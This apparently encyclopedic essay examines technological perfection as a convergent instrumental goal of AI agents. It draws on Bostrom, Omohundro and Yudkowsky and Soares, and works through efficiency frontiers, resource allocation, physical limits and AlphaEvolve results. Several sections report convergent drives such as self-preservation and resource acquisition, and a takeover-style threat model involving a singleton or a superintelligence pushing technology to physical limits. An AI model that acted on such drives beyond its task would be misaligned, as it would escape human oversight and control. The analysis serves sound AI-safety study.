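# Technological perfection as an instrumental goal: efficiency, know-how and infrastructure

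## What it means for an agent to want better technology

Technological perfection is the goal of finding better ways to turn what an agent has into what it values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the goal in *The Superintelligent Will* and argued that it is one of five that intelligent agents with very different aims would come to share. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to compute digits of pi may value entirely different things, but better machines and methods help both. The idea comes from the literature on advanced AI, where people can use the goals that nearly all such systems share to predict part of what a system will do, even if they do not know what it ultimately wants.

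The claim is hard to dispute in general terms, but it can be difficult to tell whether a particular plan, such as an AI's plan to rewrite a factory's timetable, is a case of seeking better technology or something else.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and convergence

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else the agent wants. A baker who wants to feed a town also wants a hot oven, but would stop caring about ovens if the town could get bread another way.

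The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Bostrom makes this point about survival. Humans seem to value their own survival for itself, while an AI could place no such value on it and still protect itself because it has work to finish. Similarly, an engineer who loves a well-made engine for its own sake has a final goal that concerns technology. Technological perfection in Bostrom's sense is always instrumental, so an agent can drop it when it no longer serves the agent's final goals. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals when it learns something new, even though it has reason to keep its final goals fixed. An AI that is looking for a better furnace today may stop tomorrow without changing its final goals.

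Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. If he is right, we can infer almost nothing about a system's final goals from the fact that it is very intelligent. His instrumental convergence thesis is that we can still predict some of its instrumental goals. He argues that some of these goals raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

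Something can be useful for a wide range of goals but only in a narrow range of situations. A stack of firewood, for example, helps nearly anyone in a cold place, whatever their goals. Better technology in general is useful across a wide range of both goals and situations. Any particular technology is less widely useful, since a better furnace helps only agents whose plans involve heating things. The thesis therefore supports the general goal of better technology much more directly than it supports any specific project, and predicting the project requires knowing something about the agent's circumstances.

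The "therefore" in the thesis is also somewhat doubtful. An agent won't necessarily prioritise a subgoal just because it would help, since effort spent on one helpful thing is taken from another. Most office workers would gain from typing faster but never practise. Bostrom's reply, so far as he has one, is that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it really has. This is why he works mainly with a hypothetical superintelligence, whose instrumental reasoning far exceeds any human's. But recognising a reason doesn't settle how strong it is compared with the agent's other reasons. Bostrom also limits what the thesis predicts, writing that one can expect such an agent to pursue the shared goals without being able to foresee the specific actions it will take.

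He sorts the shared goals into five categories:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists later can act later to bring its goal about.
- Goal-content integrity: an agent that keeps its present final goals will go on working towards them.
- Cognitive enhancement: an agent that reasons and decides better is more likely to succeed.
- Technological perfection: an agent with better methods gets more of what it values from what it has.
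- Resource acquisition: an agent that controls more matter, energy, computing power, money or time can do more with them.

### Bostrom's passage on technological perfection

The first of Bostrom's three paragraphs on this goal contains most of what one needs to classify cases. He writes that agents "may often" have instrumental reasons to want better technology. "At its simplest", this means seeking "more efficient ways of transforming some given set of inputs into valued outputs".

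In that definition, "given" means that the inputs are fixed. If an agent gets more output only by putting more in, its technology has not improved, and this distinguishes the goal from acquiring resources. "Valued" means that the output must matter to the agent. A method that doubles the production of something the agent has no use for is not an improvement for that agent. One therefore cannot rank technologies from better to worse without saying for whom. Bostrom draws this conclusion too, using the Luddite weavers' opposition to mechanised looms as his example, and adds that an agent must also weigh the benefits of a technology against what it takes to get and use it.

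Bostrom's first example is a software agent that wants more efficient algorithms so that its mental functions run faster on given hardware. The hardware is the fixed input, and thinking is the valued output. This is a slightly awkward first example because an agent that thinks faster can also reach better decisions by a deadline, which sounds like cognitive enhancement, a category he discussed only a page earlier. He does not comment on the overlap. The example does establish that he uses "technology" to include methods that exist only as code and the methods by which an agent itself runs.

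In the other illustration, agents whose goals require building things might value engineering technology that lets them create a wider range of structures, more quickly and reliably, with fewer or cheaper materials and less energy. Most of these improvements fit the definition easily. Using less energy per structure means more structures from the same energy, and greater reliability means less input is scrapped. Speed also fits if time counts as an input.

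Being able to build "a wider range of structures" is different from building more efficiently. Someone who learns to bridge a gap that no earlier method could span has not become more efficient at bridging it, since there was no earlier rate to improve on. It seems most natural to read Bostrom's "at its simplest" to mean that efficiency is the simplest case, and that the goal also includes gaining the ability to do something new. The example can be made to fit the efficiency formula, but only by saying that the old method yielded zero bridges from any amount of steel.

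His boldest claim, in the third paragraph, is about a singleton, which in the 2012 paper means an agent without serious rivals or opposition, able to settle global policy alone. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) had defined the term somewhat more broadly, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world government could qualify if no independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach, and so could a sufficiently powerful machine. Even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced might qualify if it coordinated behaviour tightly enough.

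Bostrom argues that a superintelligent singleton would have instrumental reason to perfect the technologies that make it better able to shape the world to its own designs. These would probably include space colonisation using von Neumann probes, which are automatic spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. He also thinks molecular nanotechnology, or some more capable manufacturing technology, would serve an extremely wide range of final goals.

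The claim is about a singleton because much of what complicates the case for an ordinary agent is the presence of other agents. A company that develops a new process has to worry that a competitor will copy it or that a government will forbid it. A singleton has no such rivals, so its decision is closer to a plain comparison between the resources a technology requires and how much it serves the singleton's goals. For the same reason, we can infer little from the claim alone about an AI that works among people, firms and other AIs. The claim is limited even for a singleton. Bostrom speaks of the technologies that would help it shape the world, which is a large class but excludes any it would never use, and in a footnote he lists reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped.

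An agent can pursue technological perfection without aiming for flawless technology, despite what the name suggests. The definition is comparative throughout, referring to better technology, more efficient ways of doing things and improved engineering. An agent can have good reason to improve its technology and equally good reason to stop before the technology is flawless.

The direction has a limit, which Bostrom calls technological maturity, a state in which capabilities are close to the most that physics allows. Heating a tonne of metal to its melting point takes some minimum amount of energy in any furnace, and a furnace that needed barely more than this would be close to mature in that one respect. Full maturity would mean coming close to such limits everywhere. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists,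 Bostrom has proposed in several publications that all capabilities the laws of physics allow will eventually be obtained, provided that scientific and technological development does not cease. This conjecture about where continued effort leads does not imply that any given agent has reason to keep up the effort.

### The argument before and after Bostrom

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the underlying argument several years earlier, and Bostrom credits him with two pioneering papers on it. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) starts from the fact that anything an agent might do, whether computing or building, uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). An agent with more of these can do better at almost any goal. Omohundro described rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility",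 where expected utility is the value an agent places on possible outcomes, weighted by how probable it thinks they are. This is the same picture of inputs and valued outputs, with the whole agent in place of the machine.

From that picture he derived four "drives". The efficiency drive leads an agent to make better use of the same resources in performing the same tasks, so that it can do more. The self-preservation drive leads it to keep itself running, the acquisition drive to get more resources, and the creativity drive to look for new subgoals that would raise expected utility.

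Omohundro changed how he grouped the drives over the years. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) opened with self-improvement. A system can alter its own software or physical structure, and because such changes can last for the whole of its future, it has strong reason to find the good ones. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a chess-playing robot because chess seems such a harmless goal. A robot that searches more efficiently plays better chess in every later game, so it has a reason to rework its own algorithms. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) grouped the drives under self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. Its argument for the efficiency drive also applies well to technology in general. A system has to discover and implement an efficiency improvement only once, but benefits from it for as long as the system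 lasts, so an agent that expects to last should want its improvements early. Omohundro took part of that text from a journal article, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), whose abstract lists replication instead of self-improvement.

None of these lists has a separate heading for technology. Omohundro sorted the drives by what an agent is doing about its resources: using them better, keeping itself in a position to use them, or getting more. A new technology can help with all of these, so it appears under several headings. The abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), his paper for the 2007 summit, attributes atomically precise physical structures to the efficiency drive and new devices and processes to the creativity drive. Elsewhere he counts new ways of generating energy under acquisition.

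Bostrom's category of technological perfection does not correspond to any single drive in Omohundro's scheme. Omohundro's efficiency drive includes subgoals that need not involve new technology, such as moving existing resources to a part of the system where they do more good. A fusion reactor is plainly better technology for Bostrom, but Omohundro would mention it when explaining why agents want more energy. Neither classification is mistaken, but whether a subgoal falls under "efficiency" or "acquisition" for Omohundro does not determine whether it counts as technological perfection for Bostrom.

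They also disagree about the word "drive". Omohundro uses it to mean a tendency that an agent will act on unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom thought it suggested an inner urge that willpower sometimes resists. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, although filing them serves many human purposes. Bostrom's wording fits technology better, because an AI may seek a better furnace only because it has worked out that one would help, without feeling any urge to have it.

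In their 2025 book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate their argument that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) compare an AI's instrumental goals to stopping for fuel, which almost all drivers need to do at some point, whatever their destination. They go further than Bostrom on technology, writing that a superintelligence would like to push its technology to the limits of what is physically possible. It would want this whether or not it cared about technology for its own sake, because more powerful technologies would help it solve its other problems and gather resources for its other preferences. They expect it to favour technologies that it can deploy quickly and soon operate without human help, and to build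 research facilities early to speed up further development.

The claims "may often have instrumental reasons" and "to the limits of what's physically possible" differ in strength mostly because they concern different agents. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI with a very large number of strange preferences, many of them open-ended, so that however much it achieved, doing more would still be worthwhile. If an AI is like that, it follows fairly naturally that it would seek technological maturity. For an agent with a modest and well-defined task, the argument needs further steps, and Bostrom's weaker claim is the safer starting point.

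### A plant with four ways to make more

Suppose an AI runs a metalworking plant. Each day the plant receives 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity and makes 1,000 units. Metal is plentiful, so electricity limits production. A fifth of the electricity keeps empty furnaces hot, which leaves 80 MWh for production, or 0.08 MWh per unit.

Write *E* for the daily electricity, *w* for the share that idle furnaces waste and *c* for the electricity that goes into each unit. Then

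output = *E* × (1 − *w*) / *c*

and today's figures give 100 × 0.8 / 0.08 = 1,000. The AI can raise output to 1,250 units a day in four ways.

The AI can install a better furnace, one that needs 0.064 MWh per unit instead of 0.08. It can obtain more electricity, 125 MWh a day, and run the plant exactly as before, without reducing waste. It can plan better, forecasting deliveries and orders accurately enough to schedule the work so that no furnace is ever hot and empty. Or it can divide the work better. If several copies of the AI each handled one order from start to finish, furnaces might wait while a copy was busy elsewhere. Having one copy do all the loading and another all the firing could end the waiting.

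| | Electricity per day (MWh) | Share wasted on idling | MWh per unit | Units per day | Units per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 20% | 0.080 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Better furnace | 100 | 20% | 0.064 | 1,250 | 12.5 |
| More electricity | 125 | 20% | 0.080 | 1,250 | 10 |
| Better planning | 100 | 0% | 0.080 | 1,250 | 12.5 |
| Better division of work | 100 | 0% | 0.080 | 1,250 | 12.5 |

Each such proposal raises output by the same amount, so the size of the increase doesn't show what kind of gain it is. Bostrom's definition, which holds inputs fixed, settles part of the matter. The extra electricity leaves the plant at 10 units per MWh, and the plant's methods have not improved. The furnace raises the figure to 12.5 and is a clear case of better technology. Better planning and a better division of work each raise it to 12.5 too, but the figure doesn't show whether they count as better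 technology. A better timetable might be a new method that any plant could adopt, or it might only be the product of an AI that has become better at thinking. A better division of work involves no new equipment, and people disagree about whether a way of organising work is a technology.

The other judgement is whether this particular agent has reason to seek the gain, which does not follow from the furnace being better technology. If the furnace takes a year to build and the plant closes in six months, an AI that cares only about this plant's output has no reason to start. If the AI's task is to fill a standing order for 1,000 units a day, it has no use for the extra 250 units. The furnace would let it fill the order with 80 MWh, but the value of that to the AI depends on whether it has another use for the 20 MWh saved.

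## How efficiently an agent uses what it has

Judging an efficiency gain takes four pieces of information. The metalworking plant can illustrate each of them.

1. The inputs. The plant uses electricity, metal, furnace time and the AI's own computing time.
2. The valued output. The AI wants finished units, so hot furnaces and busy conveyor belts count for nothing in themselves.
3. The binding input. An input binds if a little more of it, with everything else unchanged, would raise output. At the plant, electricity binds and metal does not.
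4. The production frontier, which is the most output that known methods can draw from each amount of input.

An agent becomes more efficient when it gets more of the valued output from the same inputs, as in Bostrom's definition, or the same output from less of an input that matters. The frontier helps distinguish gains made by catching up with existing methods from gains made by finding new ones.

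### Catching up with known methods and finding new ones

In 1957 the economist Michael Farrell published a way to measure how efficiently a producer uses its inputs. According to *The Tale of Two Research Communities* (Førsund and Sarafoglou, 2003), most earlier statistical work had described average performance. Farrell allowed that many producers might be wasteful, so he compared each one with the best practice observed.

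His score for technical efficiency is the input that best practice would need for the same output, divided by the input the producer actually uses, holding the mix of inputs constant. Suppose a workshop uses 10 hours of labour and 10 units of fuel to make a batch of tools, and the best workshops with the same mix need only 8 of each. The first workshop's technical efficiency is 0.8. If an hour of labour and a unit of fuel each cost $1, the batch costs $20, and would cost $16 without the waste.

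A different mix of labour and fuel might cost even less. If the cheapest known way to make the batch takes 3 hours of labour and 9 units of fuel, it costs $12, and the workshop's price efficiency is 12/16, or 0.75. Multiplying the two scores gives an overall efficiency of 0.6, which is also the ratio of $12 to $20. Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004), in *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement*, describe technical efficiency as avoiding waste and price efficiency, which they call allocative efficiency, as avoiding misallocation.

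We can also score output instead of input. Kumar and Russell, in *Technological Change, Technological Catch-up, and Capital Deepening*, compare countries by dividing each country's actual output by the most that best practice could produce from the same labour and capital. At the metalworking plant, this ratio separates two improvements that looked identical when we counted only units per MWh. Suppose other plants already know how to schedule work so that no furnace stands hot and empty. The plant's score then depends on whether those other plants also have the better furnace, at 0.064 MWh per unit.

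| | Units per day | Most that known methods allow | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, before anyone has invented the better furnace | 1,000 | 1,250 | 0.80 |
| After the plant adopts the known timetable | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1.00 |
| After the plant invents and installs the furnace | 1,250 | about 1,562 | 0.80 |
| Today, if other plants already use the furnace | 1,000 | about 1,562 | 0.64 |

The timetable brings the plant up to the frontier. The new furnace raises the frontier, but the plant still wastes a fifth of its electricity on idling, so it remains proportionally as far below the frontier as before. The last row also shows that an agent's efficiency can fall because someone else has found a better method, even if the agent changes nothing.

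Both improvements count as better technology under Bostrom's definition, which covers any more efficient way of doing something, whether or not it is new to the world. But we should expect an AI to pursue them differently. An AI well below the frontier can gain by buying, copying or learning what others already do, while one at the frontier has to do research, which usually takes more resources and may fail.

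The frontier in these measurements is only the best performance observed, so a high score can mislead. Kumar and Russell studied 57 countries between 1965 and 1990, and Sierra Leone, one of the poorest, scored a perfect 1.0 in both years. Taken literally, this means that Sierra Leone used what it had as well as anyone could and was poor only because it had so little capital. Kumar and Russell suggest it may be more plausible that their method misses the true frontier, especially where there is little capital per worker. An AI doing a task that nobody else performs would also score 1.0, because there would be nobody to compare it with.

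They also found that the frontier had expanded rapidly for economies with a lot of capital per worker and not at all for those with very little. A new method can therefore be a real advance and still not help an agent that lacks the equipment to use it.

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, drew a frontier for software by plotting the size of programs that perform a single task against their average running time. The most straightforward program lies in the middle. A programmer can shrink it by compressing parts of it, but the computer then takes time to decompress them as the program runs. A larger program can run faster because it can contain separately optimised code for different cases, or store answers that it would otherwise have to work out again.

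The program at the far end of the curve of speed against space is just a table of every answer. A table for multiplying two 8-bit numbers needs 65,536 entries, which is easy to store, but one for two 32-bit numbers needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Extra space never has to make a program slower, but each added unit generally increases speed less than the one before.

Omohundro's curve marks the limit of what is possible, whereas Farrell's frontier marks the best anyone has done so far. If a programmer finds a faster program of the same size that nobody had thought of, Farrell's frontier moves, but Omohundro's curve stays where it was and the programmer gets closer to it. Replacing a small, slow program with a large, fast one moves the agent along the curve, trading memory for time. Whether this is an improvement depends on which of them the agent is short of.

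### Dividing one resource among several uses

An agent can waste resources even if each of its activities is as efficient as possible, because it may give too much to one activity and too little to another. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, the best division of a resource is one where a little more of it would add the same expected utility in any activity.

Omohundro first derived it for two programs that share a fixed amount of memory, where the aim is to minimise their total running time. If a little extra memory would speed up one program more than the other, moving memory to that program reduces the total. The agent can keep gaining this way until a little extra memory would speed up both equally. Omohundro compares this to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressures are equal.

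Suppose an agent has an amount *S* of some resource and puts *x* into one activity and *S* − *x* into another. If the activities are worth *f*(*x*) and *g*(*S* − *x*), their total value changes with *x* at the rate *f*′(*x*) − *g*′(*S* − *x*). This rate is zero at a maximum between the two extremes, so *f*′(*x*) = *g*′(*S* − *x*) there.

Suppose an AI has 100 hours of computing to divide between scheduling, which gets *x* hours, and design, which gets *y*, and the total value is 2√*x* + 4√*y*. An extra hour of scheduling adds about 1/√*x*, and an extra hour of design adds about 2/√*y*. These gains are equal at the best split, so √*y* = 2√*x* and *y* = 4*x*. Since the hours must add up to 100, scheduling gets 20 and design gets 80. The total value is then 2√20 + 4√80, or about 44.7, compared with about 42.4 for an equal split. At the equal split, another hour of design would add about 0.28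 and another hour of scheduling only 0.14, so moving hours to design increases the total.

Equal marginal gains reliably indicate the best split only when each activity has diminishing returns. If the total value were *x*² + *y*², the marginal gains would be equal at 50 and 50, but that would be the worst split, worth 5,000 compared with 10,000 for putting everything into one activity. The marginal gains may also never be equal. If every hour of design were always worth more than any hour of scheduling, the AI should do no scheduling.

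Finding the best split also takes resources. In the example with square roots, the best split of 90 hours is worth exactly as much as an equal split of 100. If the AI would have to spend more than 10 of its 100 hours finding the best split, it would do better to divide all 100 equally. Omohundro argues more generally that an agent should divide its resources between acting and thinking about how to act, and that this doesn't lead to an endless regress, because at some point acting is worth more than further thought.

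It is less clear whether moving 30 hours from scheduling to design counts as better technology. The inputs are the same and the valued output is higher, which is all that Bostrom's wording seems to require. But the AI has invented nothing, and each activity turns hours into value exactly as it did before. Considered separately, each activity was already on its frontier, although the AI's work as a single process with 100 hours of input went from about 95% efficiency to 100%.

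I think the most useful distinction here is between a decision and a method, though the line isn't sharp. Moving 30 hours once is a decision about how to use resources. It makes the agent more efficient but gives it nothing to reuse on a different problem. A program that works out the best split every morning from that day's figures is a method, and another plant could copy it. An AI that sets out to write one is seeking better technology in a fairly ordinary sense.

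### How much room physics leaves

Landauer's principle is that erasing a bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

The bound follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy can't decrease. A system that could equally well be in any of *W* states has entropy *k* ln *W*, so a bit that might be 0 or 1 has entropy *k* ln 2. After erasure the bit is certainly 0, so its entropy is *k* ln 1, or zero. The entropy of the surroundings must therefore rise by at least *k* ln 2. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*, so *Q* must be at least *kT* ln 2. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

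Dividing a computer's power by the number of operations it performs each second gives its energy per operation, which can be compared with the bound. A hypothetical processor that drew 1,000 watts and performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would use 10⁻¹² joules per operation, about 350 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. This ratio exaggerates the room for improvement, because a single operation on long numbers can erase many bits. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the processor would use about 350,000 times the minimum.

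Omohundro described a far more efficient computer that the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler had designed on paper, using mechanical parts built with atomic precision. It would perform about a billion operations a second on 60 nanowatts, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which is still some 20,000 times the minimum for one bit. Omohundro called the design very conservative, but nobody had built it, so it is better evidence of what physics might permit than of what an agent could readily obtain.

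Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, and a computation doesn't always have to erase any. Adding 3 and 4 to get 7 loses information if the computer keeps only the 7, since 7 could also have come from 2 and 5. If it also keeps the 3, it can run the addition backwards to recover the 4. A reversible computation keeps enough information to undo every step.

In the procedure Omohundro describes, the computer runs the whole computation forwards, copies the answer into a separate register, and then runs everything backwards, which returns the rest of its memory to its original state without erasing it. In principle, the unavoidable heat then depends on the length of the answer, not the length of the computation. For a computation that would ordinarily erase 10¹² bits to produce a 1,000-bit answer, the theoretical minimum heat falls by a factor of a billion.

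Reversible computing isn't better for every agent, because running the computation in both directions takes about twice as many steps and keeping the intermediate information can take a lot of memory. An AI with a fixed supply of energy and plenty of time might want it very much, but one with a deadline and cheap electricity probably wouldn't.

The laws of physics can allow an improvement that no one has a design for. Omohundro went on to argue that building and dismantling physical objects also has no minimum heat output in principle, provided that the builder knows where every atom is and makes and breaks the bonds slowly enough. When he presented a manufacturing device that Drexler had proposed, Drexler, who was in the audience, objected that Omohundro was overstating what it could do and that it would certainly not work reversibly.

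It is harder to say how much algorithms can still be improved. Omohundro cites the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who showed in 2002 that a single procedure can solve any well-defined problem, on large enough instances, in at most five times the time the fastest possible program would take. The procedure mostly runs the best program it has found so far, and uses the remaining time to search for proofs that another is faster. But as Omohundro notes, the result isn't directly practical, and it doesn't show how far an existing program is from the best one.

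### Superconducting cables on an unknown planet

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that efficient machinery can be evidence of an optimizing process even when we don't know what the machinery is for. You might land on a distant planet and find a huge structure of metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables that carry a steady current without losing energy to resistance. Even if you didn't know whether the builders were making cars or computers, you would still conclude that someone had built the structure for some purpose.

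A very wide range of projects require moving energy from one place to another, and the best way to do so depends little on what the energy is used for. An agent that makes diamonds and an agent that makes paperclips could easily want the same cable. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies*, a reference page on subgoals that many agents would share, extends the point to meshed gears and rigid pipes. A pipe is worth making rigid if the best layout of the factory stays the same for a long time.

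The cable is good evidence of builders because builders with many different purposes might make one, and natural processes almost never would. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten planets with builders has such a cable, but only one in a million planets without builders does. Finding the cable then multiplies the odds in favour of builders by 100,000. Even someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against builders should end up at 100 to 1 in favour.

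Advanced agents with different purposes would tend to converge on the best way to move energy, even if that isn't superconductors. The argument does depend on many purposes requiring energy to be moved, and Arbital includes a condition of this kind, that producing power centrally has to be efficient. An agent that could generate all the energy it needed on the spot would have little use for long cables.

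Optimization is also not proof of intelligence, because natural selection can produce efficient structures without planning. Omohundro applies his resource balance principle to animals, whose hearts and lungs should be sized so that enlarging either would bring the same benefit. Ruling out natural selection takes a further argument, for instance that no living thing could grow a high-voltage superconducting cable. And since the inference from the cable to intelligent builders relies on many purposes leading to the same cable, we can learn very little from it about which purpose the builders had.

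### Savings that AI systems have found when people asked for them

AI systems already find efficiency gains of the kinds described above. Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs. According to The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms*, a scientist or engineer supplies a starting program and a configuration. The language models propose altered versions, automated tests run and score them, and the system builds its next round of proposals from the best ones. This method works only where a computer can measure whether one program is better than another.

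One of the problems was how to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine with idle processors but no free memory can't take on another job, so the processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve found a better rule, which Google Cloud credits with recovering 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. The rule only reallocates what Google already had, but it is a repeatable method, simple enough for people to read, so it counts as technology rather than a decision.

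AlphaEvolve has also contributed to chip design. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit so efficient and counterintuitive that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. The company doesn't say how much the circuit saves, so the claim is hard to weigh, but it does give figures for other work. A new rule for reorganising data in Google's Spanner database cut the amount of data written, relative to the amount requested, by 20%. For FM Logistic, a logistics company, the system found routes 10.4% more efficient than the previous ones, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year.

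In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported a different project, in which agents based on its Gemini 4 model looked for more efficient algorithms for quantum computers. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) describes how several independent teams of agents worked on each problem. An idea had to pass a formal check in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, before it could enter a shared notebook. Every four hours, agents from each team met in a virtual conference to compare proposals.

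The resources needed to run a circuit for studying nuclear fusion fell by a factor of 11.8, and those for a routine that calculates arcsines fell by a factor of 290. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) explains that resources are measured here as the number of error-corrected qubits (the basic units of quantum memory) multiplied by the number of operations of a particularly resource-intensive type. The Lean proofs are good evidence that the new circuits do what the researchers specified within the stated limits, but they can't show how good the old circuits were. If the arcsine routine the researchers used for comparison was well below the best available, part of the 290-fold gain came from catching up with existing work.

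In all of these projects, people chose the problem and decided what would count as a better answer. The results are evidence that AI systems can find better methods, sometimes where skilled engineers had already looked, but not that the systems would look for them without being asked.

### Savings that do not help the agent

Using less of one input may not help an agent if a different input limits its output. If the metalworking plant used half as much metal per unit, it would still make only 1,000 units a day, because it wouldn't have enough electricity to make more. The saving would help only if the AI could do something else with the spare metal, such as sell it to pay for electricity.

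The input that limits output can also change partway through an improvement. Suppose the plant's loading equipment can handle at most 1,100 units a day. The better furnace could produce 1,250, but the plant would make only 1,100, and saving more electricity would not raise output until someone improved the loading. Similarly, AlphaEvolve sped up one heavily used routine in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, but Google Cloud reports that this cut total training time by only 1%.

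The quantum circuits show why combining several inputs into one measure of resource use can be risky. For the fusion circuit, the number of qubits fell from 5,650 to 4,338, a factor of about 1.3. Since the combined measure fell by a factor of 11.8, the number of resource-intensive operations must have fallen by a factor of about nine. For someone with a 5,000-qubit computer, the reduction in qubits matters most, because only the smaller circuit will run. Someone with 4,000 qubits can't run either version, so the reduction in operations doesn't help them yet. Infobae reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges the full scientific simulations would still need more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers are likely to have.

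A change can also increase something that is easy to measure but that the agent doesn't value. Suppose a faster process raises the plant's production from 1,000 units a day to 1,250, but also raises the share of defective units from 2% to 24%. The number of sound units then falls from 980 to 950. If the AI values sound units rather than total output, the faster process is worse technology for it.

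This mistake is easy to make when a measure stands in for a more distant goal. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve improved a model used to find workable ways to run an electricity grid, raising the share of cases in which the model found one from 14% to over 88%. This is a large gain for an agent whose aim is to find workable plans quickly. An agent that wants cheaper electricity would need to know how much the plans reduce the cost of running the grid, which this percentage doesn't measure.

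## Models of physics and engineering know-how

An AI designing a better furnace needs to predict how a design will perform before anyone builds it, because it can't build a thousand furnaces and keep the best, as AlphaEvolve can with programs. Making that prediction usually requires a model of the physics. Someone also has to build and run the furnace well, which takes know-how, the ability to carry out a procedure that works.

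An agent can have an accurate model of physics without engineering know-how, or the reverse. Smiths made good steel for centuries before chemists worked out that carbon hardens it, and a physicist who can calculate how heat moves through a furnace wall may be bad at laying the bricks. An agent seeking better technology may learn more physics or practise a technique, but it has reason to do each under different conditions.

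### Knowing what is true and knowing how to do things

In his Nobel lecture, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2025) divided ideas into propositional knowledge, or knowledge "what", and prescriptive knowledge, or knowledge "how". The work for which he shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics relies on this distinction. The fact that heat escapes faster through a thin wall than a thick one is propositional knowledge. A procedure for lining a furnace is prescriptive knowledge, and it can work or fail but can't be true or false.

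Models of physics and engineering know-how each help an agent get more of the other. An agent can use a theory of heat to design a new lining, and if the lining performs worse than expected, the agent may need to correct the theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) describes how scientists in the 16th and 17th centuries began to insist on precise measurement, controlled experiments and reproducible results, which improved this feedback. One of its examples is the steam engine, which people improved using the science of the time.

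Mokyr argues that even if inventors have already found most of the easy improvements, advances in science bring harder ones within easy reach, and the best improvements may be among the hardest to reach now. He admits that he can't be sure, since he is extrapolating from the past. If he is right, an AI that can no longer improve a furnace much by adjusting it could still have good reason to study heat.

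Even a detailed written procedure can leave something out. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and called this kind of knowledge tacit. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and at twice the speed, the curve needed to correct a given lean is a quarter as sharp. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it is not enough to enable a beginner to ride.

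Some tacit knowledge just hasn't been written down yet, and an AI could acquire it from better records or from video. Other skills may require practice, because they depend on feedback from a particular hand or machine. But an AI might not have to practise as often as people do. Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents might be able to download skills from one another. If one copy of an AI learned to control a robot arm, other copies with identical arms might be able to use the same software immediately, even if nobody could explain how it worked.

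### From a physical model to a working furnace

A model of the physics can save an agent from building things that won't work. Suppose each unit at the metalworking plant contains 150 kg of aluminium, which electric heaters melt from cold. Heating and melting a tonne of aluminium takes about 0.3 MWh, so each unit needs at least 0.045 MWh. The plant has 80 MWh a day left after idling, enough for at most about 1,780 units. If someone offers the AI an electric furnace that supposedly makes 2,000 units from the same 80 MWh, the AI can turn it down without a trial.

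That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. A heat pump takes some of its heat from its surroundings, so it can deliver more energy as heat than it uses as electricity. The calculation doesn't rule out using a heat pump, although building one that works at the melting point of aluminium would be extremely difficult.

The AI can also use a model to compare designs that might work. Heat flows through each square metre of a furnace wall at the rate *k*Δ*T*/*L*, where *k* is the thermal conductivity of the material, Δ*T* is the temperature difference between the two faces and *L* is the thickness. If *k* is 0.2 watts per metre per kelvin, a wall 10 cm thick with a temperature difference of 1,000 kelvin loses 2,000 watts per square metre. Doubling the thickness would halve the loss, saving 200 kilowatts over 200 square metres of wall, or 4.8 MWh a day. The AI can compare this saving with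 the price of the extra bricks before anyone builds the wall.

If the AI doubts its model, it can look for an experiment in which a rival model predicts something different. Suppose a small test furnace at 600 kelvin, in a room at 300 kelvin, loses 10 kilowatts. If most of this loss is conduction, it should grow in proportion to the temperature difference, and if most is radiation, in proportion to the difference between the fourth powers of the two temperatures. Both models fit the measurement, so repeating it at 600 kelvin wouldn't help the AI choose between them. At 1,200 kelvin, however, the conduction model predicts a loss of 30 kilowatts and the radiation model about 170, so even a fairly crude measurement would distinguish them.

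### When better physics is worth having

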